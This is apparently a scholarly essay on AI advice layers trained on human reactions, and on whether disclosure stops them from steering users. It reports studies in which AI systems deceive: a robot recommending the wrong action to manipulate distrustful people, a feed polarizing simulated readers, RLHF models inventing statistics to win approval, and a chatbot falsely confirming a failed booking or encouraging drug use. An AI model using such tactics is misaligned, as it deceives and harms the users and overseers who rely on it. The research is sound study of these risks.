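People increasingly check one AI's advice with another, and this gives an adviser a further reason to shade its recommendations. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, model an adviser who knows how a user combines advice and chooses a recommendation to bring her final estimate to a target T. The user starts with her own estimate M and may also consult a personal AI assistant, which will give the number P. She takes a weighted average of whatever she has. The best recommendation is

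T + (T − M) / a + Δ × (T − P)

where a is the weight she gives the adviser relative to her own estimate. The factor Δ is larger the more likely she is to consult the assistant.

Suppose the true value is 100, the user's own estimate is 80, and she gives equal weight to her estimate and the adviser's recommendation. An honest recommendation of 100 would leave her at 90, so the adviser recommends 120 to bring her to 100. If she also always consults an assistant that gives 70, and weights all three numbers equally, the best recommendation rises to 150. If she consults the assistant only half of the time, no single recommendation brings her to 100 in both cases. The best compromise is about 129, which leaves her at about 105 without the assistant and about 93 with it.

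The target can be the truth, but Liu and Sinchaisri note that it can also be an institution's own objective. The formula is the same for both. To get the user without an assistant to 130, an adviser recommends 180. Correcting people's errors therefore requires the same knowledge of their reactions as exploiting them, and a vendor can switch from one to the other by changing the target.

These results assume that the user treats each recommendation as an honest but imprecise estimate. The rational doctor who knew the rule behind her recommendations would instead read "120" as 100, so the exaggeration would have no effect.

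Liu and Sinchaisri also had 69 people forecast figures for a city government, such as the number of applications for a grant. In some rounds, the researchers secretly adjusted one AI's recommendation so that it missed the true figure by the same amount as the other AI's, but in the opposite direction. Participants' average error was 24.9 in these rounds and 30.3 with unadjusted advice, but the difference of about 5.5 has a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of 15.4 to an increase of 4.5. The researchers also used the true figures to make the adjustments, which no real adviser could do. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that this kind of steering helps.

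The model does clarify how an adviser's incentive depends on its influence. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) argues that a system with little power over people will have little incentive to change them. If exaggeration carries no penalty, the formula implies the reverse, because a user who gives the adviser only a tenth of the weight she gives herself has to see 300 before she arrives at 100. Liu and Sinchaisri also consider an adviser who is penalized for departing from a reference recommendation. If the reference is the honest 100 and the penalty is a quarter of the squared distance from it, the best recommendation is 110 for the user with equal weights and about 106 for the user who gives the adviser a tenth. So the argument holds when the penalty is large enough, although the penalty in this example greatly reduces the exaggeration without eliminating it.

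### Adherence, accuracy and the user's own goals

Designers have good reasons to take users' reactions into account. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, note that algorithmic assistants often fail to improve human decisions, and they propose designing recommendations around their causal effect on those decisions. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, prove that when people follow recommendations only some of the time, advice designed for full compliance can produce much worse results than no algorithm. Whether steering helps the user depends on which reactions the vendor counts as success.

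The crudest score is adherence, or how often people follow the AI. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet reject it as a goal. In a field experiment they cite, merchants at a car parts retailer overrode an algorithm's recommendations 71% of the time, which lowered profitability by 5.8% overall. But their overrides raised profitability for products at the growth stage, where the algorithm had little historical data. A layer trained for adherence would have discouraged the profitable overrides along with the unprofitable ones.

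Final accuracy is a better score, but it leaves out everything else the user cares about. At the online retailer Alibaba, researchers suspected that warehouse workers sometimes chose larger boxes than the algorithm recommended because they were easier to pack. A score that counts only the cost of boxes and time treats that choice as an error.

To compare the scores, suppose following the AI means extra paperwork for the screener. If she follows it in every disagreement, the paperwork is as bad for her as losing five right decisions per 100 images. The table shows what each layer would learn to display and how much better or worse off she would be than with no advice, in right decisions per 100 images.

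| AI's true advantage | Scored on adherence | Scored on final accuracy | Scored on the user's own goals | Scored on predicting the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | displays 40: +15 | displays 40: +15 | displays 40: +15 | displays 20: +7.5 |
| 2 points | displays 40: −3 | displays 40: −3 | displays 0: 0 | displays 2: −0.15 |
| −20 points | displays 40: −25 | displays 0: 0 | displays 0: 0 | displays −20: 0 |

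When the AI is much better than the screener, all three reaction-based scores reward an overstatement that helps her, and honesty would give her only half of the possible gain. This is the best case for steering, but it requires that she react too weakly to the truth and that the score match her goals on those images. When the AI is only slightly better, the accuracy score still rewards the overstatement, although the extra right decisions aren't worth the paperwork to her. The adherence score rewards it even when the AI is worse than she is.

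Scoring the layer on the user's own goals avoids these losses, but it doesn't make the displayed numbers true. The layer shows an advantage of 20 as 40 and an advantage of 2 as 0, because those numbers lead her to the choices that are best for her. The control incentive remains, but it now benefits the user. Some people will find this acceptable. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* treats incentives as one of four aspects of manipulation, alongside intent, covertness and harm, and a layer that openly served the user's goals would do well on at least the last of these.

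The screener would have trouble telling whether her layer was scored on adherence or on accuracy. Both kinds show her the same 40 whenever the AI is better than she is. They differ only on images where the AI is worse, and she would need to know the right answers to recognize those images.

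## What have systems trained on human reactions done?

A causal diagram shows which kinds of influence a score would reward, but a system may not learn them in training, or may learn them and gain little. Researchers have trained robots, decision aids, news feeds and language models on human reactions. In some studies the people were simulated, and their beliefs followed a formula the researchers chose. In others, real people took part but the researchers recorded mainly their decisions, so any change in belief has to be inferred. A few studies asked people directly what they believed.

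### Deciding what to recommend and when to help

Whether a system misleads people can depend on how it expects them to react. In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) simulated a person and a robot searching 15 sites in a town for threats. The robot scans each site first and recommends either wearing protective gear or going in without it. Gear prevents injuries but takes time. The robot chooses recommendations to minimize the expected total loss from injuries and delay over the rest of the mission, accounting for how each one will affect the person's trust. Trust rises when a recommendation proves right and falls when it proves wrong, and wrong recommendations count twice as much as right ones.

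The researchers compared two user models, without any real participants. In both, a trusting person follows the robot's recommendation. A distrustful person ignores it and decides from their own information in the disuse model, but does the opposite of what it recommends in the reverse psychology model.

With the reverse psychology model, the robot's best policy was to manipulate the person. When trust was low and the robot wanted the person to wear gear, it recommended going in without it. That recommendation usually proved wrong, which lowered trust further and made the person more predictably contrary. In one set of runs that began with trust at 33%, trust ended at 22% on average and the mission penalty was 768 points. A robot that wrongly expected distrustful people to ignore it gave honest recommendations, which raised trust to 48% but also raised the penalty to 878 points. Manipulation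 helped people who really were contrary, but when people simply ignored a robot they distrusted, it increased the penalty from 711 to 809 points.

With the disuse model, the robot never misled anyone, although it still did better when people trusted it. Both models have the same diagram, with trust on the path from recommendation to score. The difference is that in the disuse model, people who distrust the robot ignore its advice, so the robot gains nothing from distrust and can do no better than give correct advice.

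Guo, Shi and Yang also tried rewarding recommendations that proved right, with a bonus that shrank as the mission went on. The bonus stopped most of the manipulation, except at the end of the mission, when extra trust was no longer useful. But with contrary people and low initial trust, it worsened the mission score from 768 to 833 points, where lower is better.

A layer that chooses only how much help to give has fewer ways to mislead. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) trained such a layer on data from real people in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They used offline reinforcement learning, which finds a good policy from records of past interactions, without experimenting on new users. Participants judged which of two sets of exercises better suited a fictitious person. On each question, the layer could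 offer no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both.

The researchers first gave 142 online participants these kinds of help at random. They then defined 64 situations by facts such as the participant's record so far and whether the AI was right. For each situation, an algorithm estimated which kind of help led to the most correct answers. Buçinca and colleagues trained another version of the layer to maximize how well people later performed without help.

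They tested the results on 316 people and then on another 964. With the accuracy-trained layer, people made better decisions than when they always saw the AI's recommendation and explanation. Some groups did better than the AI alone. In the second experiment, people with a low "need for cognition" (a personality measure of how much someone likes demanding thinking) were right 77% of the time with this layer, compared with 73% for the AI. The version trained for learning taught people more than the accuracy-trained one only in the first experiment, and only for people low in need for cognition.

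The accuracy-trained layer succeeded mainly by withholding help when the AI was wrong. It could do this because the researchers gave it information about whether the AI was right on each question, a simplification they acknowledge. A layer in actual use could not do the same, because it would not have that information. The gain in accuracy is therefore better evidence for the value of knowing when an AI is wrong than for the value of predicting people's reactions.

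One thing the layer learned does depend on people's reactions. When the AI was wrong, the layer sometimes gave people low in need for cognition the button instead of no help. In the training data, these people had pressed the button only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for the others. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that for this group, offering help had become much the same as withholding it. The effect was benign, since it kept people from seeing a wrong answer, but the offer worked because people would probably not accept it.

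This study also asked participants at the end how much they trusted the AI and how much they thought they had learned. In the second experiment, people high in need for cognition believed they had learned more with the accuracy-trained layer than with constant recommendations, although their test scores did not differ significantly. This is side-effect influence, because the layer was scored only on whether the current answer was right.

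Giacchetta and colleagues trained their policy for showing or hiding the AI's prediction on people's recorded answers with and without it. In a task where people had to spot fraudulent emails, always showing the prediction lowered accuracy on test cases from 79% to 76%. The policy raised accuracy to about 81% when it could show the prediction for at most 30% of the emails. A simpler policy, which showed the prediction when a classifier was least certain, never did better than showing nothing. Uncertainty indicates how hard a case is, but not whether the AI's prediction will help a person with it.

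They then ran two user studies with 545 people in total, who each classified 20 emails or 20 noisy photographs. For some participants, the policy decided when to show the AI's advice. The others requested it themselves, up to the same limit. On photographs, people were right 80% of the time when the policy decided and 77% when they requested advice themselves. On emails, the difference was not significant (82% and 83%).

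People's responses to unrequested advice may explain the result for emails. They followed advice they had asked for 96% of the time, but followed unrequested advice from the policy only 85% of the time. Had they always followed the unrequested advice, their accuracy would have been 85% instead of 82%. To explain the difference, Giacchetta and colleagues cite psychological research in which people value outcomes more when they produce them themselves. A simpler explanation may also be that people tend to ask for advice when they are unsure, and then have less reason to reject it. The researchers compared responses to the same emails, but the participants who requested help on an email were probably those who most needed it.

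Accuracy and adherence do not measure what the participants believed about the AI. But the 3 points they lost by rejecting advice could create pressure to steer users. A policy that can only show or hide a prediction cannot recover those points, but a vendor whose layer could also choose its words would be tempted to train it to sound more convincing.

### One user model, two goals

Li and Yin (2024) showed in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* that a single user model can serve opposite purposes. They left the AI's prediction unchanged and altered the explanation shown with it. Such explanations score each feature of a case by how strongly it pushed the AI toward its prediction. For example, a defendant's earlier crimes might get a high score when the AI predicts that the defendant will reoffend.

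The researchers first collected decisions from 272 people on four tasks: judging whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, whether a text is biased, and whether a text is toxic. For each task, a small neural network learned to predict people's decisions from the case, the AI's prediction and the explanation. These user models predicted the decisions correctly between 65% and 79% of the time.

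To produce an altered explanation, Li and Yin started from random scores and adjusted them until the user model predicted the decision they wanted. They required only that the scores add up in favor of the AI's prediction. They didn't use the AI, so the altered scores contained no information about how it had reached its prediction.

About 1,200 new participants then saw either ordinary or altered explanations. In one version, the researchers acted as an attacker trying to get people to judge that men earn more than $50,000 and women don't, and that Black defendants will reoffend and white defendants won't. They set similar targets for the two text tasks. On three of the four tasks, people who saw these explanations made significantly less fair decisions by at least one of two measures of how error rates differ between groups.

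In the other version, the researchers wanted people to decide well. Their target was a combination of the AI's prediction and an independent human judgment, which was generally more accurate than either alone. This time, the altered explanations raised accuracy on three of the four tasks. The exception was spotting toxic texts, where people were already right more than 80% of the time.

Both versions used the same user models and the same method of altering explanations, and differed only in their target. This is good experimental support for the theoretical point that correcting people's errors takes the same knowledge as exploiting them.

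Participants rated the altered explanations about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the ordinary ones, whichever goal the researchers pursued. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to notice anything wrong. The ratings are only indirect evidence of this, since each participant saw only one kind of explanation. They measure what participants thought of the explanations, but participants' beliefs about the defendants or the texts can only be inferred from their decisions.

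### Changing users to earn later clicks

In the experiments with explanations, each alteration was meant to influence one decision. A system that deals with the same person many times can also change that person now to benefit later. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied this with a simulated news feed that recommends 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a reward for clicks.

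The five simulated users differ in how likely they are to click on each source. The most left-wing one starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. Some research has found that exposure to opposing views can make social media users more polarized, so the researchers built a simple version of this effect into the simulation. When users see articles from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on articles from their own.

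The feed learned to exploit this effect. With a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying the user's leaning. In the second quarter it recommended mainly right-wing articles, which earned few clicks but polarized the user. In the second half it recommended left-wing articles and collected the extra clicks. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it used the same tactic on simulated users it had not encountered in training. The simulation gave it no way to polarize the centrist user, so it recommended centrist articles to that user.

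Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. By their definition, a feed exploits it if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned if recommendations could not change users. They also tested a simple rule that recommends at random for the first third of the session and then sticks with the source that has earned the most clicks per article. This rule earned similar rewards, but the feed settled on the polarizing policy each of the several times they retrained it. Training can therefore produce a feed that steers users even when a much simpler policy does about as well.

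Since the researchers wrote the rule by which opinions shift, the simulation can't show that real readers would react this way, but it shows how an algorithm would exploit such a reaction if it exists. The tactic works only because the score includes later clicks. Buçinca and colleagues trained their layer for accuracy and ignored all future questions, so the training could not reward influencing people now to improve later results, though it could still reward influencing the current answer.

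### Language models trained for approval

A language model can write any text, so it has many more ways to influence people than a system that selects articles or levels of help. Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In its usual form, people rate sample answers, and a second model, which is a kind of user model, learns to predict the ratings. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high predicted ratings.

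In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on real people. One language model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote computer programs. The researchers gave 35 people three minutes to check each answer and 10 experienced Python programmers ten minutes to check each program. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from before or after the training.

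The training made people approve more outputs but barely improved the outputs. Approval rose by 6 to 9 percentage points for answers and by 14 for programs. The researchers tested whether people had become easier to mislead by looking at questions that the models got wrong both before and after training. In one version of the question-answering experiment, evaluators accepted 41% of these wrong answers before training and 65% afterward. For programs, the share rose from 30% to 48%.

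This study came closer than most to observing beliefs, because evaluators stated how confident they were that each output was correct. They reported complete confidence in more wrong answers after the model was trained. The payment scheme discouraged people from saying they were unsure, and Wen and colleagues warn against reading the numbers as true probabilities. The increase is still direct evidence that the training affected what people believed.

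The trained models invented statistics, quoted selectively and made more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Their programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on tests they wrote themselves, which the faulty programs often passed. One program passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 27% of the full set. The researchers had noticed that evaluators tend to write about two simple tests per program, so they trained the programming model by rewarding it for passing the two easiest tests, without using people's ratings. This rough imitation of evaluators' habits was enough to produce programs that misled real people.

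Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their outputs were actually correct. These models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which indicates that the score used in training, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem. However, the reward depended only on the final answer, so training encouraged neither influencing people nor explaining answers well. The models' arguments were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

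Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a language model to get a thumbs-up from users. Other language models simulated the users, so no real person's beliefs changed. The researchers chose four situations in which they expected trouble, including conversations with a chatbot therapist and requests to book a trip. In the trip conversations, the booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see this. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by raising doubts about the weather.

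In the therapy conversations, the researchers varied the share of users who would reward the chatbot for encouraging harmful behavior such as drug use. Even when only 2% would, the chatbot learned to recognize these users from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful behavior, while still giving the others appropriate advice. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, it scored no worse than before training. A reliance layer that uses a person's past record could in principle treat users differently in the same way, and its average results would not reveal this.

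The researchers also had another language model screen each training conversation and discard those it classified as harmful. In the booking conversations, this stopped the model from lying about the booking. But the model was still rewarded for approval, and it learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. This is the closest parallel in these experiments to the relocation objection, because the influence moved from false statements to advice.

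Both experiments used models with at most 27 billion parameters, which are small and weak by current standards. The results are better evidence about what this kind of training rewards than about how today's chatbots behave.

### The combination these studies leave out

None of these studies combines an honest confidence report with an openly labeled layer trained on human reactions. Vodrahalli and colleagues tuned their altered confidence display to human reactions, but the confidence it reported was false. How far the other studies' results apply to the combined design depends on which part of it those studies share.

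The layers of Buçinca and colleagues and Giacchetta and colleagues do the most similar job and are the best evidence against expecting harm. Real people used them, the researchers scored them on the accuracy of those people's decisions, and the decisions often improved as a result. But these layers had at most four options, so their good results are weak evidence about a layer that can display any number, such as the one that showed the screener an advantage of 40 points instead of 20.

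Li and Yin tested something closer to that freedom. Their AI's prediction stayed the same while a component tuned to people's reactions produced the explanation beside it, and people's decisions followed whichever target the researchers chose. Leaving the prediction unaltered therefore did not protect people from the influence of the explanation. This supports the relocation objection, but participants had every reason to think the explanation described the AI. An open label would at least have disclosed that the explanation was meant to guide them. They also had no confidence report to check it against.

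The simulations show that an optimizer will use false advice, polarization or flattery when its simulated users reward it, and that a small change in the user model can remove the incentive to mislead. Simulations can't establish how many real users of a decision aid react as the simulated users do.

The three experiments with decision aids were also limited by their short length, as participants answered no more than 33 questions each. A doctor or a screener might use a reliance layer every day for years, long enough to learn how it behaves or to form lasting false beliefs about the AI.

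To test the objection directly, researchers would give two groups the same honest confidence reports and a layer with the same open label. For one group, they would train the layer to predict the AI's true advantage, and for the other, to maximize final accuracy. They would then record the screeners' decisions and ask them how much better they believe the AI is than they are. If screeners in the second group answered 40 points and those in the first answered 20, the reaction-trained layer would have changed the second group's beliefs despite the honest 80% confidence report shown next to it.

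## Does openness stop a recommendation from steering?

An open label is the least a vendor can disclose about a reliance layer. The vendor could also explain what the layer is for, publish the rule it follows, disclose its training score and data, or show the evidence behind each recommendation. These disclosures help to the extent that they let a user detect an overstated recommendation and correct for it.

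### What a user can do with each disclosure

In the earlier example, a layer trained on final accuracy showed the screener a 40-point advantage for the AI, whether the true advantage was 20 points or only 2. The table shows what she could work out about that figure on an image where the true advantage is 20 points.

| What the vendor discloses | Example | What she can work out |
|---|---|---|
| That this is guidance | "Reliance recommendation" | Nothing about the size of the advantage |
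| Its purpose | "Helps you decide more accurately" | Very little, since displaying 20 and displaying 40 both fit this purpose |
| Its rule | "Shows 40 if the AI is more accurate than you on this type of image, otherwise 0" | The AI is ahead by an unknown amount |
| Its training score and data | "Trained to maximize the accuracy of earlier users' final decisions" | The AI is probably ahead, but the size of the number may mean little |
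| The reason in this case | "On 400 earlier images of this type, the AI was right on 320 and you on 240" | The AI is ahead by 20 points |

The label keeps the screener from reading the 40 as part of the AI's own confidence report. It doesn't reveal the overstatement, because people reasonably expect the numbers in guidance to be accurate. If the vendor admitted that the layer exists to increase use of the AI, the screener would suspect that 40 is too high, but she wouldn't know whether to subtract 5 points or 35.

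The screener can't tell from the screen how far to trust the display, but she could if she knew which score was used to train it. If the score was adherence, she can ignore the display, since it would show 40 even where the AI is worse. If it was accuracy, she can trust the layer on whether she or the AI is better, but not on the size of the gap. She would first have to work out what a learning algorithm would do with each score, and few screeners could. The training data also matter, because a layer tuned to cautious beginners will overstate the AI's advantage by more than a confident user needs.

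In this case, only the reason gives her the true figure without her having to reason about the layer, as long as the counts come straight from the records. Li and Yin's participants generally didn't notice when the researchers had tuned explanations to their reactions, so a layer that wrote its own reasons could overstate those too without her noticing.

### Knowing the rule and being steered anyway

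Suppose the vendor publishes the rule, and the screener reasons perfectly and knows that the AI's true advantage is 20 points on half of the images marked 40 and 2 points on the other half. When she sees 40, she correctly concludes that the AI is ahead by 11 points on average, so the display no longer misleads her.

The recommendation still steers her. She now expects the AI to get an average of 11 more decisions right than she would per 100 images marked 40. As before, the paperwork of always following the AI is as bad for her as losing five right decisions per 100 images, so she follows it on all the images marked 40. After subtracting the paperwork, she gains the equivalent of 15 right decisions per 100 images where the AI's advantage is 20 and loses 3 where it is 2, an average gain of 6. If the screen had shown the true advantages, she would have kept her own answers where the advantage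 was 2, and her average gain would have been 7.5. Publishing the rule corrected her belief, but she made the same decisions she would have made by taking the 40 at face value.

For a less rational screener, publishing the rule can even reduce accuracy. Suppose she still follows the AI with a probability equal to the advantage she believes it has, divided by 40. She was right on 71% of these images when she believed the advantage was 40. Once she reads the 40 as 11, she is right on only 63%, below the 65% she would reach if the layer displayed the truth.

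Knowing the rule matters more when the score conflicts with the user's interests. In the earlier pooling example, the AI was right in 30 of 100 hard cases, and a doctor who knew the rule broke even. If the layer recommends relying on the AI in all 100 cases, a doctor who takes every "rely" to mean that the AI is right will follow it each time and end up 40 points down. Knowing the rule would therefore leave her 40 points better off, and honest labels would add another 30.

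Economists call a reader sophisticated if she considers why she is seeing a message, and naive if she takes its content at face value. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, show how much outcomes can differ between the two. They study an algorithm that picks a few true facts about a case, such as a job application, and shows them to the person who decides, without recommending anything.

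In a version of one of the paper's examples, a case has two features. One is 0 or 1, the other is 0 or 9, and all four combinations are equally likely. The algorithm may show only one feature. It shows the small one if the two add up to an odd number and the large one if they add up to an even number. A sophisticated reader can always deduce the hidden feature. If she sees that the small feature is 0, she knows the sum is odd, so the large one must be 9. A naive reader who sees the same 0 learns nothing about the large feature and guesses its average, 4.5. Across all four combinations, her mean squared error is 10.25, compared with 0.25 if the algorithm always showed the large feature. So the rule that works best for sophisticated readers makes a naive reader's error 41 times as large, even though everything on her screen is true and the designer wants her to succeed.

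Guo and Spiess expect real people to be a mixture of the two types and recommend designing for naive ones. They also find that showing more facts isn't always better. In a simulation with data on about 1,500 homes, a naive reader formed better estimates from at most ten well-chosen facts about each home than from all 43, because a true fact can mislead in an unusual case. They assume that the designer and user share a goal, but note that a designer with a different goal could still deceive people by choosing which true facts to show.

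A vendor who publishes the layer's rule therefore protects only the users who read it and can work out what it implies. The other users are like the doctor who believed every "rely" recommendation.

### Labels, warnings and exposed tactics

The closest experiments on disclosure involve other kinds of advice, and several concern political persuasion by chatbots. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to tell users they are dealing with an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether this kind of notice makes people harder to persuade. They had 1,500 British adults talk to the same chatbot, which argued for one of 60 policies, and varied only the notice on the screen.

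Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among participants who received no notice. It rose by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated, even though 98% of them remembered the label afterward. It rose by only 6.3 points among other participants, who saw both the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method and an order to conceal its goal.

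The researchers found that almost everyone knew they were talking to an AI with or without the label, which probably explains why it failed. Labels on written messages do no better. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* describes a Stanford-led study of 1,601 Americans, in which policy arguments moved support by nearly 10 points whether people believed that an AI or a human expert had written them. These labels identify the source of a message, while a reliance layer's label identifies the message as guidance, so the results don't carry over directly. But the reliance layer's label is likely to have the same weakness, because a sentence that advises a screener to follow the AI is obviously guidance, and a heading that labels it as such adds little.

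The chatbot's instructions disclosed its purpose and something close to its rule, and they halved its influence. Participants saw all of this at once, so the experiment can't show which part helped. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that the effect may fade as people get used to such notices, which a screener would see thousands of times. They also point out that the value of a statement of purpose depends on its writer's honesty, and argue that such statements should be binding and open to audit.

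A general warning that a chatbot may try to persuade people may work about as well as one that also reveals which side it will take. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that language models can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, such warnings reduced the chatbots' influence by about 48%. In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would take. In theory this should help them discount its arguments, but it made no significant difference. Attitudes moved 3.2 points less with the general warning and 3.5 points less with the specific one.

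These participants were probably being cautious in general rather than working out how biased the chatbot was. Caution protects people from a system that works against them, but it also weakens the effect of good advice. If a warning led the screener to halve the weight she gave the displayed advantage, her accuracy on the images would fall from 80% to 70% when the layer displayed 40, and from 70% to 65% when it displayed the true 20.

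The largest reduction in steering came from a system that flagged manipulative messages as they appeared. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked a chatbot for advice on everyday topics. The researchers had secretly instructed it to steer them toward something harmful, such as taking high risks with their money. After the chatbot's third reply, about half of the participants saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, a tag marked each manipulative reply, and clicking the tag highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic and described the hidden aim it might serve. On a 100-point scale, people's beliefs moved 3.3 points toward the chatbot's goal with this interface, compared with 15.3 points without it.

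Before each reply, the chatbot wrote down its intended tactic and aim, and the interface displayed that plan, an advantage few other interfaces would have. When Smith and colleagues tried to have a language model detect the tactics from the conversation alone, its labels agreed with those of human readers barely more often than chance. A reaction-trained layer has no written plan to display. Training adjusts it until 40 gets the best score, and the layer may contain no record that the number is inflated. Someone would have to discover the inflation by comparing what the layer displays with the true advantage.

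Exposing the tactics also greatly reduced participants' trust in the chatbot's intentions, but it reduced their willingness to act on its advice by less. When they pushed back, they disputed the content of the advice about six times as often as the chatbot's motives. These results give some reason to think that a screener would make more use of evidence about the case in front of her than of information about the layer's purpose.

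### Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest

Law and professional ethics have long relied on disclosure to deal with advisers who profit from bad advice. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested disclosure with jars of coins. One group of participants guessed how much money a jar held and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers with better information sent them a suggested value. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high, and some of those had to disclose that incentive.

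The advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose their interest, and the people guessing didn't discount the advice enough to make up for the exaggeration. Disclosure left the advisers with more money and the guessers with less. According to Cain and his coauthors, the advisers exaggerated because they expected people to discount what they heard and felt that fair warning entitled them to be biased.

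A reaction-trained layer has no conscience for disclosure to ease, but it would still learn to exaggerate to offset discounting. If a disclosure led screeners to give the displayed advantage half as much weight, continued training on final accuracy would teach the layer to display 80 instead of 40, even if nobody intended it, and screeners would again follow the AI in every disagreement. A disclosure that reduces influence at first may therefore stop doing so once the vendor retrains the layer on the new reactions.

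The harm to people who receive the advice is less certain than the exaggeration. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reported similar losses in an experiment with house prices, but when Sunita Sah repeated the experiment in 2019, she found that disclosure had little or no effect on the people being advised. They were not clearly less accurate, but they didn't discount the advice more either. On this evidence, disclosing the conflict may not harm the people being advised, but it doesn't protect them.

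Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) explain in *The Limits of Transparency* that people need a model of how an adviser behaves to discount the advice correctly. People who know that an adviser profits from high guesses still don't know how many dollars to subtract, just as the screener who knows a layer's purpose still doesn't know what 40 stands for. The researchers add that people may learn how to respond after many rounds of feedback, but doubt that most real situations offer enough of it. A screener who later learns the true diagnoses might get enough.

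Disclosing a conflict of interest can even make people more likely to follow advice, though they trust it less. In experiments that Loewenstein, Cain and Sah describe, participants chose between two die rolls for prizes, one worth more than twice as much as the other on average. Some advisers would win a prize of their own only if the participant picked the worse roll. When the adviser recommended the worse roll, 52% of participants followed the advice if they didn't know about this interest, and 81% did if the adviser had disclosed it. Participants who were told reported less trust in the advice, but also more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about refusing, since refusing now implied that they thought the adviser was corrupt.

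People don't worry about insulting a reliance layer, so this pressure may be weak when the adviser is software. It could return if a senior colleague chose the system or reviews the cases where people overrule it. This resembles the penalty for overruling in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. The experiments also suggest ways to reduce the pressure. People followed the bad advice less often when the disclosure came from an outside source, when they chose in private, or when they had time to think first.

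### Influence that works in the open

A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing, and it often works like a recommendation. In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) asked people to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a form that sets out which treatments they would want near death. The researchers had already ticked answers for five treatments, such as dialysis or a feeding tube. On some forms the ticked answers favored prolonging life, and on others they favored minimizing discomfort.

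Among people who didn't know about the defaults, 46.9% of answers favored comfort when comfort was the default and 30.2% did when the default was to prolong life, a difference of about 17 points. Other participants learned before they started that the researchers had divided people into two groups with opposite defaults. For them, the figures were 50.7% and 41.2%, a difference of about 10 points. When people who had learned of the defaults only afterward filled in a blank form, the two default groups' answers still differed by 11 points.

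The choices were hypothetical and the participants unusually well educated. With advance disclosure, the default's effect was statistically significant only for dialysis and for the five treatments combined. But participants knew that others had received the opposite default, so the ticked box gave them no information about which treatment was better. A rational person would have ignored it, yet more than half of the effect remained. An openly labeled reliance layer that preselects "follow the AI" could influence people in the same way, even if they fully understood how it worked.

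Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, seem at first sight to show that open influence works much better than hidden influence. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. One group used a chatbot for eight weeks that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the single open conversation by 0.36, which correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

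The tenfold difference can't be attributed to openness, because the groups also differed in how much persuasion they encountered. The covert chatbot could try to persuade users only if they raised the subject, while the open conversation was entirely about it. The open conversation also came at the end of the study, so its effect probably had less time to fade. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr isolated openness by holding the conversation constant and varying only what people knew about it. In their experiment, disclosing the intent to persuade reduced the effect.

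The field experiment is still informative about a reliance layer, because such a layer's greatest strength is exposure. Its advice appears on each case, at the moment of decision, to someone who is looking for help. The 21 points show that people can change their minds even when they know a system is trying to persuade them.

### Can open influence be manipulation?

A vendor might accept that an open layer still steers people but argue that this isn't manipulation, since nobody is hiding anything. Whether this defense works depends on what counts as manipulation.

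In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence. In their view, a manipulator covertly interferes with someone's decision-making, often by exploiting a weakness. A person who knows about the attempt can treat it as one more fact to weigh. Smith and colleagues use a similar definition for AI systems. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) makes a related distinction between persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation, which deceives them.

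Even on this account, an open label doesn't stop the layer from steering. The screener who sees "reliance recommendation: AI better by 40 points" knows that someone is guiding her, but not that the real figure is 20. The exaggeration changes her decision, and it stays hidden until she learns the rule or sees the evidence. The experiment with defaults also casts doubt on the idea that people can simply weigh an influence they know about, since its participants knew about the ticked boxes and couldn't fully set them aside.

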